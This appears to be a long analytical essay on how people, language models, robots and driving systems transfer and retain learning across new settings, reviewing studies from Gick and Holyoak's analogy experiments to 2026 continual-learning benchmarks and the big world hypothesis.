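*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a medical problem to test how easily people carry ideas from one situation to another. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weak rays would harm neither. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet.

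Before they saw this problem, many of the students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general splits the army into small groups, which arrive by different roads at the same moment. In some conditions, the experimenters also hinted that a story might help, but didn't say how.

| What the students had | Share who found the solution |
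|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| The story in front of them, with a hint | 76% of 47 |
| The story memorised along with two unrelated ones, with a hint | 92% of 12 |
| The same three stories memorised, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| Only this story memorised, before a hint | 43% of 37 |
| The same 37 students, after a hint | 76% |

These figures include partial solutions. In the group of 15, only three students succeeded. Two of them had only partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Gick and Holyoak think that probably only one of the 15 noticed and applied the analogy. Forgetting doesn't explain the result, because students without the hint had recalled an average of 34 of the 43 statements in the general's story, compared with 32 for students with the hint.

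So most of the students could use the story, but few thought of using it. The groups of 12 and 15 are small, but other researchers have found the same pattern. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and found that people did significantly better with a hint. According to Pedone et al. (2001), about 10% of people in earlier experiments solved the problem with no story, about 30% solved it after a story without a hint, and roughly another 50% solved it once they got the hint.

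Transfer sometimes misled the students. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students first had to find their own way to capture the fortress. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 went on to propose spreading the radiation over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. This doesn't work, because the healthy tissue would receive as much radiation as the tumour. Even a helpful story narrowed the range of solutions students suggested. With no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, but only 2% did so after reading about the general.

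Detterman (1993) goes further and argues that people don't regularly transfer what they learn. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, makes the milder claim that students often fail to realise that concepts they have already learned apply in a new context.

These experiments are too pessimistic a guide to shopping abroad. A supermarket in Cologne looks very much like one in Leeds, whereas a tumour doesn't look like a fortress, so the shopper doesn't need a hint to see that the old plan applies. The shopper only has to adjust details, and can see which ones from the shelves, the till and other customers. The experiments do count against using people as a standard of effortless far transfer. One student who solved the problem said he had been thinking of an advertisement about mending the filament in an expensive light bulb with lasers from several angles, but people remember such leaps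 partly because they are rare.

An experimenter who puts notes from Leeds into a model's context window and says they may be useful is giving the model the same hint that raised the students' success rate from 20% to 92%. A fair comparison with people would either give them that hint too or leave the model to find the notes itself.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Researchers have mostly studied transfer in language models by changing the rules of a familiar task. They state the new rule in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to notice the change. The model should do about as well as before if it has a general skill, and worse if it depends on examples like those in its training data.

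Adding column by column and carrying works in any number base. The digits of a number count ones, tens and hundreds in base 10, but ones, sevens and forty-nines in base 7, so in base 7 the sum of 5 and 4 is written 12, meaning one seven and two ones. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested language models on changes of this kind. The models usually did better than chance under the altered rules but consistently worse than under the ordinary ones. Separate checks of whether the models understood the new rules found that GPT-4 usually did, so misunderstanding the instructions can't explain most of its drop in performance.

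The longest dispute has been about letter puzzles. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat students on several kinds of analogy. In one puzzle, abcd turns into abce, and the solver has to say what ijkl turns into. Most people say ijkm, because the last letter moves one place along. Hodel and West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reproducing its training data, and tested it on an invented alphabet. For example, if e and m swap places in the alphabet, abcd turns into abcm and ijkl into ijke.

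In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave such puzzles to 263 people and three GPT models. Some puzzles used an alphabet with up to 20 letters reordered, and others used symbols instead of letters. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse when the alphabet changed. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles and GPT-4 solved 45%. The difference was smaller on harder puzzles because people did badly too. On the hardest, people solved 26% and GPT-4 solved 20%.

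Lewis and Mitchell also tested puzzles in which the solver fills in a missing entry in a 3 × 3 grid of digits. In the original puzzles, the missing entry was always at the bottom right. They moved it in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

| Share of grids solved | Original | Missing entry moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

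GPT-4 beat people in the original layout and with symbols, so its skill transferred to unfamiliar characters. It didn't transfer when the missing entry was in a different position, even though GPT-4 could correctly locate the missing entry in all nine positions.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the shuffled alphabet is partly a counting test. The solver has to count through an unfamiliar list to find the letter two places after another, and language models were known to count badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used the code to find letters' positions and did about as well as people. Many of its wrong answers, like many human errors, followed a valid but less abstract rule.

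The reply shows that GPT-4 could draw the analogies under a new alphabet. It is weaker evidence that counting was the whole problem, because the two versions of GPT-4 got different instructions. The version without code was told to give only its answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning first, which may have helped by itself. Counting positions in an alphabet also doesn't explain why moving the missing entry in a grid mattered so much. Both sides tested models that answered without long private reasoning, so the dispute is now mainly of historical interest. Results also varied between models. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes another analogy task from that period on which Claude 3 matched people, but GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not.

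### Newer models and old habits

Models that reason before answering still have this problem. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested them on well-known puzzles that had been made trivially easy. A river-crossing puzzle, for instance, becomes trivial if the boat has room for everyone. The models did very well on the originals but tended to fail the easy versions in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals. They failed even when they could solve a problem with the same logic but a different description. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same failure in all eleven leading models it tested. They often reproduced a puzzle's known solution after a small change had made that solution wrong.

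Some of the largest drops in score occur in small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the score of a model with 7 billion weights, trained with rewards, fell from 75% to 41% when the problems stated rules that contradicted ordinary knowledge. The score of a model with 3 billion weights fell from 64% to 36%. In their written reasoning, the models reverted to memorised facts.

*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) measures more exactly how much a model's old knowledge interferes with its answers. The researchers changed facts in a database and asked identically worded questions about the original and altered versions, so any drop in accuracy comes from conflict with what the model learned in training. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy didn't drop when it only had to look up one entry. It dropped 10 percentage points when the model had to do more, such as combining tables, and 19 points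 on questions that needed the longest reasoning. Stronger models did better but were still less accurate on the altered version.

GPT-5.4-Mini could evidently read the new fact and then fail to keep using it. Similarly, a shopper abroad might read the new price of rice correctly but fall back on an assumption from home several steps later, when combining that price with a budget and a closing time. The people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments had the opposite difficulty. They had trouble noticing that the story was relevant, but most used it well once somebody pointed it out.

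Results for arithmetic are less direct. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available reasoning models on problems with numbers of up to ten digits, allowing 32 attempts at each. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest of the four combinations of base and operation, and on average, models failed all 32 attempts on 40% of those problems. The experiment was about the value of retrying, and comparing these two results would exaggerate the effect of the base because the operation also differs.

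One of their results suggests that a model can have a skill but not use it reliably. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 at the first attempt, but 98% within 32 attempts. Repeated attempts help if something can check the answers, but some tasks, such as working out change at a till, don't allow that many.

The strongest models in these tests also had trouble with longer chains of consequences. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) gave six models open questions about what would follow if some fact about the world were different. GPT-5.5 scored highest, followed by Claude Opus 4.7, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical questions, where the mechanisms are more stable. Working out distant consequences is hard even when no fact has been changed, so these scores alone don't show how much of the difficulty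 comes from the altered premise.

Training on altered rules did not solve the problem in *MatheMagic* (2025), which used mathematics where symbols or operations have new meanings that the model must infer from examples. The researchers trained a model on eight altered rules and tested it on a ninth. The effect ranged from a gain of 0.4% on one rule to a loss of 25.5% on another, which is negative transfer. The trained model could handle a new rule only if the rule was exceptionally simple. This design is close to the one needed for the invented countries, but the training changed the model's weights, and keeping a record in the context window may work better.

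None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do. Astra can probably apply new rules well, given its results in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But those games were designed to be unlike anything familiar, so a player has few old habits to overcome. A foreign supermarket is mostly familiar but differs in a few ways, and models have had the most trouble in situations like that. The invented countries should therefore include rules that contradict ordinary ones, such as a green label that means "contains nuts".

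### Robots in new homes

Robots face the same problem in real kitchens. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the American company Physical Intelligence, describes a *vision-language-action model* for household robots. This is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. Given "place the dishes in the sink", it first chooses a smaller step, such as picking up a cup, and then controls the robot's arms and wheels to carry it out. The company itself reported all the results below.

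Physical Intelligence tested the model in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer, with ten trials per task. Each task took about two to five minutes. The company says the robots succeeded consistently. The score is roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that puts away half the dishes gets about 50%.

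To see how much the variety of homes matters, the researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version was trained on the same number of different samples, so the versions with more locations had more variety but not more data. The researchers then tested them in mock homes that were not in the training data. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. Performance with objects also improved, though more slowly for kinds of object missing from the training data.

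The researchers compared these versions with a model that had trained on data from the test homes. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well, so in this test, training on varied locations made up for never having seen the test homes. The comparison did not cover tasks that both models would fail, and no human took part. The robot still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, cabinets that were physically hard to open, and spills that its own arm hid from the camera.

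The 104 locations also supplied only a small part of the model's training data. The model learned from about 400 hours of data from mobile robots working in homes, and much more from other robots and the web. Without this other data, performance fell considerably, even when the model was trained on the test homes. Data from robots with different bodies improved the household robot's performance, an example of positive transfer. Web data clearly helped the model follow instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object, probably because the web contains pictures and names of so many things.

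The robot did worse when GPT-4 chose its steps, using a description of the task and a list of common steps, than with any other method the researchers tried. The full π0.5 model did better even than a version in which a human expert chose the steps. GPT-4 had been trained on plenty of text about kitchens, but not on which steps this robot could carry out from its current position.

*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) names two successors to the design from other teams, the Robot Learning Collective and OpenPI Comet, which improved the part that generates movements and trained at a larger scale. It also argues for testing such robots on longer jobs that place more demands on movement and spatial reasoning before anyone decides they are ready for use.

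A robot that can work in a new home after training on 104 others has generalized well. But it isn't learning on the job as the family in Cologne does, because its weights don't change while it works. The experiment doesn't show that tidying one new kitchen makes the robot quicker in the next. A person who has used two or three kitchens can usually manage in a stranger's, and after a day there will know where the plates go.

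### Driving in new countries

Driving can show how much extra experience a new country requires, which most of these experiments do not measure. A British driver in California already knows how to steer, brake and watch for pedestrians, but has to drive on the other side of the road, learn that cars may often turn right at a red light, and get used to junctions where all four roads have a stop sign. Most people manage this on the day they arrive, though looking the wrong way at a junction is a common and dangerous case of negative transfer.

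Wayve, a British company, trains a single network to drive from sensor data without relying on detailed maps made in advance. After developing the system mainly in Britain, it began testing in the San Francisco area in 2024. Wayve says that about 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks, brought the system to roughly its British level. The company then moved on to Germany, where it says the system did better before any local training than it had at first in America. If so, learning to drive in America made Germany easier, as in the Cologne example. These are the company's own measurements, from test drives with a human ready to take over.

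Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, prepares more heavily for a new city. It makes detailed maps and has people drive its cars there before the cars drive themselves. In Tokyo, its first city outside the United States, local professionals began driving the cars by hand in 2025 to map the streets and collect data. Waymo uses the same core system in every city, but the added maps and local driving make it hard to tell how much the cars could do in a new country without them. Some of this preparation would be a reasonable precaution even if the cars could manage without it.

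Five hundred hours is far more than a tourist needs, but a tourist only has to drive well enough to rent a car, whereas a company wants evidence that its system will be safe over millions of miles. Calculating transfer with the formula above also requires knowing how many hours of American data a network that had never driven in Britain would need to reach the same level. If it needed 50,000 hours, for example, transfer from Britain would be 99%, but the system would still need far more practice in the new country than a person does. A system can therefore transfer nearly everything it has learned and still learn slowly, because it started with so much more experience.

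## Keeping what was learned

What a family learned in Leeds can help them in Cologne a month later only if they remember it. People remember the useful parts of such a trip without much effort. A language model keeps the experience only if a harness stores it or a developer trains it into the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't count external notes when they gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storage, but several groups have since tested systems that are allowed to keep notes.

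*Continual learning* means getting better over a sequence of tasks without losing earlier skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a long test of professional work for AI agents, describes it with an update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

- θₙ stands for the model's weights after n updates.
- sₙ is everything the system keeps outside its weights, such as notes and saved procedures.
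- eₙ is the experience available for learning, including any feedback.
- Uₙ is the procedure that computes the new weights and the new stored state.

An agent that keeps a diary changes s but not θ, while a developer who retrains a model changes θ. The rule covers even a system that gets worse with every update, so continual learning also requires the system to improve its later performance and keep its earlier skills.

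### How a network forgets

Suppose a network has one weight, w, which is its estimate of the price of a loaf of bread. A loaf costs £1 in Leeds and €3 in Cologne. The error is the squared difference between w and the actual price, and each training step moves w halfway towards that price.

Training starts with w at 0, so the error for Leeds is 1. After ten steps on Leeds prices, w is 0.999 and the error is almost zero. Ten steps on Cologne prices then take w to 2.998. The network now predicts the price in Cologne accurately, but its error for Leeds is about 4, four times what it was before training. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of an earlier skill when training on a new one changes the weights. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, they first described it in 1989.

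A single weight can't store two prices, but a larger network can forget too. Suppose a second weight, v, counts only in Cologne, so that the estimate is w in Leeds and w + v in Cologne. After training on Leeds, w is 1 and v is 0. The estimate for Cologne is then 2 too low, and because raising either weight reduces the error, the algorithm raises both equally. It stops at w = 2 and v = 1, which gives the right price for Cologne but twice the true price for Leeds. The values w = 1 and v = 2 would have been right for both cities.

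Mixing Leeds examples into the Cologne training, a method called *replay*, leads to those values. Freezing w after the first city also works. Replay requires keeping the old data and training on it again, and freezing leaves fewer weights free for later learning.

People rarely forget this way. A British driver who comes home after a year in Germany doesn't have to learn to drive on the left again.

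A frontier model has far more than two weights, but its tasks still share weights. Chen, Huang and colleagues note in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) that training on a few recent interactions tends to erode a model's general abilities, and that retraining after every session would cost far too much. Most agents therefore keep θ fixed and store everything they learn in s.

### Keeping the whole record

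The simplest form of s is the complete record of past sessions, which the harness puts back into the context window. Nothing gets lost in a summary, and no one has to train anything. But the record keeps growing. If a shopping trip takes 10,000 tokens, a hundred trips fill a million-token window. By then, even if the model reads the record only once per trip, it will have read about 50 million tokens, compared with one million if it had treated each trip separately. Companies can reduce the price by storing intermediate results for text the model has already processed, but the window still fills up.

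This method did well in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a test covering six kinds of work, including poker, sales forecasting and programming. Each has a hidden structure that a system can discover only by doing the work. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have names like "g2_reviews", and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

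The researchers ran every system both with its history and without it, and calculated

gain = (r₁ − r₀) ÷ (rₘₐₓ − r₀)

where r₁ is the average reward with the history, r₀ is the reward without it and rₘₐₓ is the highest possible reward. A system that scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, out of 1, has a gain of 25%. This control prevents a capable model from getting credit for learning when it would have done just as well on the first day.

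| What the system keeps | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Full record | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Memories that software extracts and retrieves (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Notes that the model writes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Notes that the model writes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

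Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record beats systems designed to manage memory. It did beat the notes and the playbook, but Mem0 achieved the same gain with the same model at the same cost. The figure for the full record with GPT-5.4 is uncertain by about nine points either way.

Even the best system gained only a quarter of what it could have. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. GPT-5.4 with the full record had almost no advantage immediately after conditions changed, so most of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Like the students who had memorised the general's story, agents did not always use their relevant experience well. The sequences contain only tens of problems, far fewer than a worker meets in a year, and the test did not include systems that update their weights.

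*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison. Agents worked through a hundred tasks in a field such as law or healthcare, ordered so that earlier tasks would help with later ones. After each task, the agent got feedback and could write a *skill*, a document of reusable instructions. In three of the fields, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.469 when the researchers reset their memory before every task. Keeping the record and feedback from earlier tasks raised the average to 0.585. Maintaining a library of skills as well gave 0.582, so the library brought no further improvement on average.

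The results differed by kind of task, which the average does not show. The skill library did at least as well as the record alone in all six comparisons on questions with one exact answer, but the record alone did better in five of six on open-ended work, perhaps because a written procedure ties the agent too closely to earlier solutions. Some of the gain may also come from learning how answers are graded. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score for exact answers rose from 0.321 to 0.857 with or without skills, and an agent can learn much about the required format from feedback without learning any medicine. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but reused them less often.

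### When notes overwrite each other

An agent that works for months eventually has to rely on notes. Notes take little effort to write and take effect at once. A person can read, correct or delete them, and a newer model can use them. But something has to decide what to write down and which notes to load, and a bad decision can make an agent forget even though its weights never change.

Chen and colleagues tested three ways of keeping notes with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. GEPA rewrites a set of instructions that the model sees in every task. Meta-Harness has a coding agent edit the instructions, the memory files and the program that runs the harness. ReasoningBank writes a note after each task and later loads the note whose task most resembles the current request. The tasks came in blocks of 50, and nobody told the system when a new block began.

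In one sequence, the agent used software functions on behalf of customers. Requests in the first block left out necessary information, so the agent had to ask for it. In the second block, nothing was missing and unnecessary questions lost marks. After the first block, GEPA's instructions raised accuracy on incomplete requests by 15.5 percentage points. The shared instructions then adapted to the second block, just as w adapted to the latest city, and only 2.5 points of this gain remained. The share of trials on incomplete requests in which the agent asked for missing information fell from 29.8% to 11.2%.

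ReasoningBank kept its old notes intact but often loaded the wrong ones. By the end of the same sequence, it retrieved a note from the block where asking was a mistake for 52% of incomplete requests, and the gain on those requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. The two kinds of request use nearly identical wording, so no similarity threshold could have separated them. A shopping agent could easily have the same problem if it learned in Leeds that shops open on Sundays, then loaded that note in Cologne, where it is wrong, because both trips began with a request for three dinners.

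Notes can also interfere with tasks that the agent hasn't learned yet. In a longer sequence, the agent worked on two databases before it dealt with any customers. GEPA's instructions then emphasised looking things up, and the agent did 6.8 points worse on incomplete requests than it did without notes.

The researchers summarise such effects in two numbers. *Plasticity* is how far accuracy on a kind of task has risen by the end of its own block. *Stability*, which is zero at best, is minus the sum of two drops in accuracy. The first is the average drop below the starting level before the block, and the second is the drop between the end of the block and the end of the sequence.

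| Method | Plasticity | Stability | Improvement at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| GEPA | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

These figures are percentage points, averaged over four sequences. GEPA learned the most and finished ahead, even though it also lost the most. Chen and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between learning and keeping what was learned, but the averages don't fully fit that pattern, because Meta-Harness learned less than ReasoningBank and was also slightly less stable.

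The trade-off can be avoided. In a sequence of three unrelated fields, GEPA added a section for each new field and left the old sections unchanged, with no loss on the earlier fields. In another sequence, it condensed seven sections about databases from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and its four-point gain on one of the databases disappeared. GEPA had no rule for when to add and when to rewrite.

### A model that writes its own training data

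Weight updates avoid some of these problems. Knowledge in the weights takes up no room in the context window, doesn't depend on finding the right note, and can include skills that are hard to put into words. But updating the weights requires computing power and suitable training examples, and it risks causing forgetting. An error is also much harder to find and remove from billions of weights than from a text file.

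In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training examples. They compare their system, SEAL, to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The model reads a passage and writes a *self-edit*, here a list of implications and restatements. A program trains the model on this text by adjusting a small set of added weights, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. An outer loop repeats this with many self-edits and trains the model to write more like those that led to the best answers. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage itself, and 47.0% after training on self-edits it wrote once the outer loop had taught it how. The latter result was slightly better than training on text written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

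In SEAL's other experiment, 72.5% of self-edits led to correct solutions to ARC puzzles. The model had only a billion weights, and the researchers first selected 11 puzzles for practice and 8 for testing that they knew it could solve with the right training settings. The self-edits only chose those settings, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples and how long to train. The model made five self-edits for each test puzzle, and 29 of the 40 succeeded. Without outer-loop training, 20% of self-edits succeeded, and the model solved none of the puzzles without changing its weights. SEAL had therefore learned to configure its own training, which is useful, but the score doesn't measure the share of all ARC puzzles it could solve.

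SEAL also relied on people more than its name suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the harness, but SEAL could only supply data and settings to a fixed training procedure. The researchers also provided the questions and correct answers that the outer loop used for rewards. In the puzzle experiment, they tested each update separately, so the result doesn't show whether the model could learn a second puzzle without forgetting the first.

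### Puzzles that come back

Notes and weight updates are hard to compare because researchers usually test them on different tasks. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), who work at Unify, a company that builds agent systems, put both through the same test. Their main test uses rules from ARC-AGI-1 and repeats each rule several times, with a new grid each time. A learner might meet the rule "fill whatever the green cells enclose" early on and again thirty rounds later with different figures. It can solve the new grid if it knows the rule, but not by reusing a stored answer.

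The learner sees a label for the rule and a grid to transform. It can request up to eight worked examples and make up to eight wrong attempts, and each example or wrong attempt adds one penalty point. After an attempt, it learns only whether the answer was right. If it never solves the grid, it receives the full 16-point penalty, so giving up never leads to a lower penalty than asking for help. The sequence has 200 rounds and 25 rules, with eight grids for each rule. A rule typically appears about three times close together and then does not appear for about thirty rounds.

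Afterwards the researchers freeze the learner and give it two tests. One has 100 new grids for the old rules, and the other has 100 rules it has never seen. If the learner has only memorised rules, it should improve only on the first test, but if it has become better at working out rules, it should improve on both.

As a control, the same learner plays everything again with its memory wiped before each grid. If U₀ is the average share of the budget that it uses with its memory wiped, and U is the share that it uses with its memory intact, then

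share saved = (U₀ − U) ÷ U₀

A learner that uses 80% of the budget without memory and 60% with it saves 25%. The measure is relative, so a learner that goes from 2% to 1% saves 50%, even though it had almost nothing left to save.

During the 200 rounds, even a learner with perfect memory has to use some of its budget the first time it meets a rule. For these rounds, the researchers therefore divide U₀ − U by U₀ − U*, where U* is the budget of a learner that uses its usual amount the first time it meets a rule and none after that.

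The two main learners were Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion weights, and GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger one. This is what they saved on the two final tests:

| What the learner keeps | Qwen, old rules | Qwen, new rules | GLM, old rules | GLM, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% | 25% | 0% |
| Its own notes, with expert guidance | 3% | about 0% | 74% | 7% |
| The examples it bought | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
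| A program for each rule | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% | – | – |

GLM's 25% is an average over three runs. In the run shown in the paper's table, the saving was 12%, which could be chance. Neither model's own notes did as well as software that just kept the examples and showed them again. This agrees with the two earlier comparisons, in which the plain record compared well with the model's own summaries. No learner in this test kept the full record, since every grid began a new conversation.

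The notes failed for ordinary reasons. GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness showed it only six notes at a time and chose them without information about which puzzle came next. GLM therefore saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna used the same harness, it had to mark a note as global to keep it for later sessions, and never did. A second harness loaded its saved skills every time, but they contained only general advice. A third never moved anything into long-term memory. None of the three harnesses kept the examples Luna had obtained.

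The expert guidance told the model to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, store it and run it the next time. With this guidance, Luna saved between 62% and 72% on the old rules, depending on the harness. The models could evidently use good notes but had not worked out how to write them. Qwen didn't benefit from the guidance alone. It saved 34% only when GLM wrote its notes and both models had the guidance.

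No kind of note made a measurable difference on new rules. Lenton and colleagues had reason to expect some benefit, because the rules share building blocks, such as rotating a shape or counting objects, that a learner could have saved and reused.

Training the weights did help with new rules, saving 29%. In this method, called DAgger, Qwen plays the game, GLM supplies the replies it would have given in the situations Qwen reaches, and training moves Qwen's weights towards those replies. Afterwards Qwen solved between 47 and 52 of the 100 new puzzles, depending on the run. Part of the improvement came from learning to operate the harness, which had hindered Qwen before training. It had solved 18 new puzzles inside the harness and 31 with a simple program that only passed its answers on. But the trained Qwen solved well over 31, and also more than the 22 to 33 it solved with expert guidance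 alone, so it must have learned something about the puzzles too.

The saving on new rules rose to 40% when the system learned from two users with different rules, and was 39% with four users. Sharing weights between users raises a privacy problem that grid puzzles don't have, because the system may reveal what it learned from one user in its answers to another.

The 29% also depends on having a teacher. GLM was a stronger model and could see the expert guidance, so Qwen learned from good answers as well as from its own mistakes. The researchers also tried training Qwen without imitating GLM, once from rewards alone and once by having Qwen teach itself, and neither worked. A person shopping in Cologne has no expert showing them the right move at each step. Still, GLM was also the teacher when it wrote Qwen's notes, and those notes saved nothing measurable on new rules. This suggests that training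 can pass on general skill that written notes, at least in this form, do not.

It's less clear how far this applies to frontier models. Most of the runs used small models on the easiest of the three ARC tests, with a single fixed sequence of rules. A stronger model might write better notes and use them better, as GLM did. It would also solve many of these puzzles right away, so it would need a harder test to have anything to learn.

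### A long exam without a control

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to ordinary work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which come from 89 occupations. Each task has five levels that an agent has to pass in order. In one task, a company uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists the corrections made since that version that affect the company's chip. It then traces a counting error, adapts the corrections, checks security and writes a notice for customers. The later levels build on its earlier findings. The agent's notes carry over from one task to the next, and its weights stay fixed.

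The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness. Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code did best. It passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one attempt at each, and 47.7% when it got feedback after a failure and a second attempt. With the second attempt, it completed all five levels in 23.3% of tasks. That run cost $721 and took 59 hours. Across all 17 combinations, the second attempt added a median of 5.3 points.

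The results don't show that agents learn poorly from experience, because the exam has no run in which the researchers wipe the agent's memory before each task. According to the paper, measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a separate experiment of that kind. The second attempt isn't a substitute, because feedback on a failed submission helps an agent repair that submission even if it remembers nothing afterwards.

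A simple calculation shows how little the totals reveal about learning. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of passing any level it reaches and never learns anything. It passes all five levels with probability 0.75⁵, or 23.7%. Levels that it never reaches count as failures, so its expected score is

(0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵) ÷ 5 ≈ 45.8%

Both figures are close to those of Opus 5. Later levels have more requirements, so a steady pass rate may mean that Opus 5 improved as the work got harder. It may also have learned nothing, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

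The grading is also strict. A level has 27 criteria on average, and the agent has to meet every one. An agent that met each criterion with an independent probability of 99% would still fail about a quarter of levels. The grader is another AI model, which agreed with human judgements on 96.9% of criteria in a sample. If its mistakes were random, about 58% of levels would contain at least one. Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels, so the grader can't have unfairly failed the agent on all of those levels. Its mistakes probably cluster in some levels or often favour the agent.

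The harness affected scores on the exam. Six models took it in two harnesses, and with a second attempt they passed an average of 28.2% of levels in one and 16.8% in the other. Better memory may account for some of the difference, but so may better handling of files and tools.

### Must the weights keep changing?

Notes and long context are arguably enough to keep what was learned. Frontier models improve at database work without any training when they have the full record in view. The best systems in the ARC-AGI-3 games worked out unfamiliar rules without changing their weights. Many failures in Lenton and colleagues' test came from harnesses that stored the wrong thing or showed it at the wrong time, and engineers can fix such faults. People who run shops or laboratories also depend heavily on written records.

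Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards, and his former student Khurram Javed think this approach can't succeed in the long run. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects even to the term "continual learning", because he thinks all learning is continual and finds it odd that a machine would stop. He thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The two also call synthetic data (training data produced by machines) "a big mistake", which seems to put them at odds with SEAL.

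Their argument rests on what they call the *big world hypothesis*. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their 2024 version, which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent can't store the right response to everything, so its knowledge is always an approximation, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is now. Bigger computers won't remove the difficulty, because they also make the world more complex. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) adds that an agent is part of its environment, so the environment must have more capacity than the agent.

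The one-weight network shows why a small learner should keep adapting. The best fixed estimate for both cities is w = 2, which has an error of 1 for every loaf. A learner that arrives in Cologne with w = 1 and updates after every purchase makes errors of 4, 1, 0.25 and so on, which never add up to more than 5.33. From the sixth loaf onwards, its total error is smaller than that of the fixed estimate. It forgets the Leeds price because one weight can't hold both, but the lower error is worth that loss for someone staying in Cologne.

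The learner in the example could instead write the local price on a piece of paper when it arrives, without changing its weight. The big world hypothesis therefore implies that θ or s in the update rule has to keep changing, but not that θ does. To conclude that θ must change, Sutton and Javed also need to claim that some of what an agent has to learn won't fit into s, or that an agent with fixed weights can't make proper use of it there.

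*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts their hypothesis with a rival, the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that bigger models are more likely to arrive at the same representation of the world, the one that best describes reality. If so, a large enough model trained in enough varied settings would handle the real world without further training. This is plausible for physics and grammar, which don't change from week to week. It doesn't help much with facts like whether the supermarket has pesto today, which no general representation of the world contains, though such facts are also the easiest to write down.

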